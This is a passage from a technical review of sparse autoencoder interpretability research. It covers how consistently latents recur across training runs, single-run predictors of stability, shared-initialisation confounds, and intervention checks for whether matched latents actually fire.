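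To measure how often individual latents recur, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$. For each latent in one run, they recorded the fraction of the other 95 runs that had a match, which averaged about 75%. They call a latent stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. They also compared several kinds of SAE, including HierarchicalTopK, which trains one SAE to reconstruct well at several values of $k$.

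| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

ReLU SAEs were the most stable but had the worst reconstruction. Raising $k$ improved TopK's reconstruction but made its latents less stable. This trade-off is not strict, since JumpReLU matched TopK's best explained variance with more stable latents, though at a higher L0. With more training, the share of unstable latents in the main TopK SAEs fell until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

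Most people can't train 96 SAEs, but two or three runs are enough to estimate a dictionary's sharing rate. Showing that a particular latent is stable takes more runs. With only two other runs, a latent that recurs 75% of the time has a 56% chance of matching in both and looking fully stable.

Researchers can also compare SAEs that differ in width or training text. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a model's representations are sparse sums of fixed "atomic" features. They prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE with a suitable L0 recovers the most common of these features first, and that wider SAEs recover more of them. Latents in a small SAE should therefore reappear in all larger ones.

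They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents in an SAE of width 4,096 had a match in every larger SAE up to width 131,072. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. SAEs of width 16,384 trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents, while the same collections shared at most 15% of their principal components.

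This contradicts the view that a wider SAE replaces everything in a narrower one. But a wider SAE offers more candidates for a match, and embeddings may behave differently from the per-token activations that most SAEs are trained on.

### Predicting recurrence from one run

Lim and colleagues looked for signs of stability that don't require a second run. They trained TopK SAEs from three seeds on layer 3 of Pythia-70M and computed six statistics for each latent, including its firing frequency and its neighbour crowding (its average cosine with the ten nearest directions in the same dictionary). They scored each statistic by the probability that it ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

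| Statistic | Score |
|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding | 0.816 |
| Increase in reconstruction error without the latent | 0.802 |
| Average value when the latent fires | 0.780 |
| Firing frequency | 0.610 |
| All six statistics together | 0.869 |

Latents in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more room for different solutions. A crowded latent could have matched a neighbouring direction in the other run instead of its real counterpart, so they compared when the matched latents fired. The median correlation between matched latents' values was 0.90, and it was even higher in the most crowded regions. The second-best matches had a median correlation of at most 0.03, so the original matches seem to be correct.

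This is compatible with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's use of decoder similarity as a warning sign, because they average over all pairs and compare SAEs with different L0 values, whereas neighbour crowding compares latents within one SAE.

A predictor fitted on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models as predictors fitted on those models. On GPT-2 small, it scored 0.77 when Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's range, but 0.41, which is worse than guessing, when they didn't. The predictor is also useful only if the autoencoder has stable latents. At $k = 256$, half the number of coordinates in Pythia-70M's activations, 69% of latents were dead and only about 16% of the live ones were stable.

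Brzozowski and Chung propose a different single-run statistic, the alignment score, which is the dot product of a latent's encoder and decoder directions. In the SAEs they examined, many latents scored near 1 and many others scored near 0. In one SAE, the score correlated at 0.65 with how closely each latent matched one in a larger SAE, but at only 0.32 with auto-interpretability. They also report that training with every score fixed at 1 makes SAEs more reproducible and almost eliminates dead latents.

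A high alignment score doesn't rule out absorption. In the earlier two-feature example of absorption, both latents have an alignment score of 1, yet the general latent never fires when the specific one does.

### Benchmark scores level off before latents match

Ghosh and colleagues asked how much data an SAE needs. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The table shows the share of latents that passed their strict test on Gemma-2-2B.

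| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Many SAEBench scores were by then close to the reference's, and some didn't improve consistently with more data. An SAE can therefore score about as well as another on a benchmark even when most of its latents have no close match in the other. This is further evidence that those benchmarks don't identify a unique dictionary.

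The smaller SAEs were not always close to the reference. One ReLU SAE trained on 5 million tokens recovered 99.3% of the loss, compared with 99.5% for its reference, so its unrecovered loss was about 40% higher. Its one-latent probing accuracy was 75.6%, five points below the reference. It also had an L0 of about 1,400, so it was hardly sparse.

These results don't measure stability across seeds. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index in both SAEs, such as latent 2,782 with latent 2,782. This would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from independent random weights, so they probably shared an initialisation. A shared start should make matching easier, which makes the 2.2% match rate more striking. Without a second 500-million-token run from another seed, we can't tell how high the match rate could go.

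The effect of data is also hard to separate from the effect of training time. Ghosh and colleagues write that they fixed the number of optimisation steps, but also that they used each selected activation only once. In batches of 2,048, 5 million activations last for about 2,400 steps and 500 million for about 244,000.

### Stable latents can be wrong

Two SAEs that start from the same weights have a sharing rate of 100% before training. If training moves the directions only a little, the rate stays high whether or not the directions are correct. For example, Korznikov and colleagues' frozen random decoders would match perfectly across runs that started with the same decoder.

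In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung claim that something similar explains the stability of Archetypal SAEs, a design intended partly to make dictionaries reproducible. An Archetypal SAE starts from the centres of K-means clusters and keeps its decoder directions within the region those centres span. Brzozowski and Chung removed that constraint but kept the starting point. The table gives the distance between dictionaries after one-to-one matching for the image model DINOv2 and for Pythia-160M. Lower values mean the dictionaries are more similar.

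| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | Explained variance, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Archetypal without the constraint | 0.068 | 0.112 | 91.4% |

An ordinary TopK SAE that started from the same cluster centres had the same distances as those in the last row. The shared start therefore accounts for the stability, and the constraint reduced it. The agreement isn't entirely arbitrary, because the cluster centres come from the data. But a fair test would run K-means again with a new seed for each SAE. The criticism needs independent confirmation, because it comes from researchers who propose a rival method for making SAEs stable.

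You can check for this problem by plotting the similarity between two runs throughout training. If it starts near chance and rises, training has produced the similarity. If it starts near 1 and falls, much of the remaining similarity may be left over from the starting weights.

Runs with different starting weights can still share other arbitrary choices. Gerasimov et al. and Lim et al. fed every run the same activations in the same order, which probably raised the sharing rates they reported. Changing the order, or using a separate sample of text as Peng et al. did, gives a harder test.

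A flawed training objective can also produce the same error in every run. In the two-feature example with one active latent, successful training would find the mixed direction from any seed, so the latent would match perfectly across runs despite being wrong.

In the comparison of SAE types, TopK SAEs were most stable at the lowest $k$, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results imply that a low L0 forces latents to mix correlated features. Choosing L0 by stability could therefore select a worse dictionary. ReLU SAEs were the most stable type, yet they had the highest absorption rate in the earlier OrtSAE comparison on Gemma-2-2B.

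Stability distinguishes a trained language model from a random one better than auto-interpretability scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but many latents still had descriptions that scored well. Stable latents therefore depend on something the language model learned, though each one doesn't necessarily match a single feature.

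### Unstable latents can be right

Suppose a model represents some quantity as a point in a plane, and an SAE covers the plane with three latents whose directions are 120 degrees apart. Any point in the plane is a non-negative combination of at most two of these directions. Another run could learn the same arrangement turned by 60 degrees. Every latent's best cosine with the other run would be 0.5, so the sharing rate would be zero. Yet both runs have found the right plane and reconstruct every point in it perfectly, so reconstruction quality gives no reason to prefer one set of directions over the other.

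Gerasimov and colleagues think this explains many unstable latents. They found that the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents described the unstable latents of other runs nearly as well as their own. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions also worked about as well on other runs as on the run it was trained on.

They then built synthetic data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in one plane. TopK SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Latents for the 20 features in the plane recurred across seeds only about 25% of the time and matched the true directions poorly, although those features were as real as the rest.

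The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the word "subspace" might suggest. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable latents effectively occupied 59–65% of the available dimensions (450 to 500 of 768), compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A subspace that large can contain many directions that are simply wrong. There are also about five times as many stable latents, and a larger set of directions tends to fill a space more evenly, so the difference in number may explain part of the gap. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that every unstable latent arises in this way.

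The unstable latents also seem to matter less individually. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions mentioned substrings more than three times as often. Gerasimov and colleagues set random groups of latents to zero, using four unstable latents for every stable one. The unstable groups fired more in total, but removing them did far less damage to reconstruction and prediction. (The latents tilted around PC1 are an exception, since they rarely recur but rank among the most important.)

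If many latents fail to match, it is worth comparing the subspaces they span before discarding the latents. One way is to take the top $r$ principal directions of one run's unmatched latents and measure what fraction of the squared length of the other run's unmatched latents lies in the span of those directions. A random $r$-dimensional subspace of an $n$-dimensional space would capture about $r/n$, so only a fraction well above that shows shared structure.

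Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the distinct latents from several SAEs, kept the ones most likely to recur, and briefly trained a new SAE from them. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. Some of its latents became less stable during that training, which suggests that unstable directions can help reconstruction.

### A matching direction that never fires

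Recovery scores such as MMCS and MCC compare only decoder directions, so even on synthetic data with known features they don't measure whether latents fire on the right inputs, which depends on the encoder. If you shuffled the encoder directions among the latents, neither score would change, but nearly every latent would fire on the wrong inputs.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, examined this gap in a toy model that compresses 32 features into eight dimensions. The model learned to represent only 22 of them. Bal trained two TopK SAEs with 128 latents each, a good one with $k = 4$ and a deliberately poor one with $k = 13$. He matched each feature to the decoder direction with the highest absolute cosine and counted a cosine of at least 0.9 as recovery. For each feature, he then set the matched latent to zero on inputs that contained only that feature and measured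 the effect on the model's output.

| | $k = 4$ | $k = 13$ |
|---|---|---|
| Features recovered, out of 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Recovered, but the latent never fires for the feature | 2 | 3 |

Setting a latent to zero has no effect if it is already zero, so these five matches failed the test completely. Their cosines ranged from 0.986 to 0.9998.

The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure of "up to 77%", which comes from an earlier run of the $k = 13$ SAE and refers to 17 of all 22 best matches. Bal identifies only one of those 17 as having a cosine above 0.9. The exact counts mean little because the results changed so much between runs. In the earlier experiments, SAEs with $k = 13$ recovered only about 11% of the features on average, but the later one recovered 18 of 22. Bal attributes the changes to different numerical settings, which led training to different weights.

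The five failures have a clearer cause, which is that the toy model stores some features in pairs with opposite directions. For example, if a latent's encoder and decoder directions are both $(0.6,\ 0.8)$, the activation $(3, 4)$ gives an encoder output of 5, so the latent fires. The activation $(-3, -4)$ gives −5, which ReLU sets to zero. The latent's direction has an absolute cosine of 1 with both activations, so both features count as recovered under the score, although the latent can detect only one.

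All five failures were of this kind. In the good SAE, for example, one latent fired on every input with feature 1 and never on inputs with feature 8, whose direction is almost exactly opposite to feature 1's. Signed cosines would have rejected the false matches, and one-to-one matching would have stopped one latent from counting twice. The audit is therefore strong evidence against absolute nearest-neighbour cosines, but weaker evidence against the signed versions that Gerasimov and colleagues and Lim and colleagues use.

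A high signed cosine doesn't show that a latent fires. The only match above 0.9 that Bal identifies in the earlier run had a cosine of 0.92, but its latent never fired because other latents always ranked above it in TopK's selection. Absorption also stops latents with correct decoder directions from firing.

The same five latents could still influence the model. When Bal forced them to negative values, the output for the missing feature rose 143 to 310 times as much as the other outputs changed on average. A TopK SAE never produces negative values by itself, so these latents can be useful for steering the model towards a feature they can't detect.

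Bal also tried the method on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts. No true directions exist for this model, so he estimated each one from the difference between the average activations of eight prompts with the concept and eight without it. Only seven concepts had a match even at a cosine threshold of 0.5, and one of the seven latents never fired. With so few matches, that result is compatible with a true rate of dead latents from below 1% to 58%. A single latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which may be due more to the crude estimates than to the SAE.

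### Checking a match by intervention

Bal's method suggests a sequence of checks for any latent that seems to match a known feature. The early checks take little effort and can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Match with signed cosines, and list every latent that is the nearest match for more than one feature.
2. Run the SAE on inputs that contain the feature and record how often the latent fires. Do the same on inputs without the feature. If the latent never fires when the feature is present, it can't detect the feature, whatever its cosine.
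3. On inputs with the feature, remove the latent's contribution and measure an effect that you specified in advance, such as the fall in the score of a particular next token.
4. On inputs without the feature, add the decoder direction at a size the latent normally reaches, and check that the same effect appears in reverse.

In a language model, step 3 works best if you subtract $z_i\mathbf{d}_i$ from the original activation. Splicing in the full reconstruction would add the SAE's error to the effect of the latent. Bal summarises the result as a specificity:

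$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{fall in the target output}}{\text{average absolute change in the other outputs}} .$$

A value near 1 means that the intervention affects the target no more than anything else. The median was 134 in the good SAE and 68 in the poor one. A value of zero could mean that the latent has a weak effect or that it never fired, so the firing rate from step 2 should appear next to it.

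How well the cosine predicts specificity depends on the SAE. Among the latents that fired, the correlation between the cosine and the logarithm of specificity was 0.86 in the good SAE but only 0.47 in the poor one, which most needed checking.

Which results matter depends on what the latent will be used for. A latent used to monitor for harmful requests has to pass step 2 on realistic text, including examples unlike those its interpretation was based on. A latent used for steering has to pass step 4. Bal recommends repeating the tests whenever someone retrains the SAE, because the new latent may behave differently even if its direction closely matches one in the old dictionary.

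Both interventions need a control, such as other latents with similar firing frequencies and values. If the effect in step 3 is small, several latents may share the feature, and removing them together should then have a larger effect. A large effect doesn't prove a match, as the latents tilted around PC1 showed.
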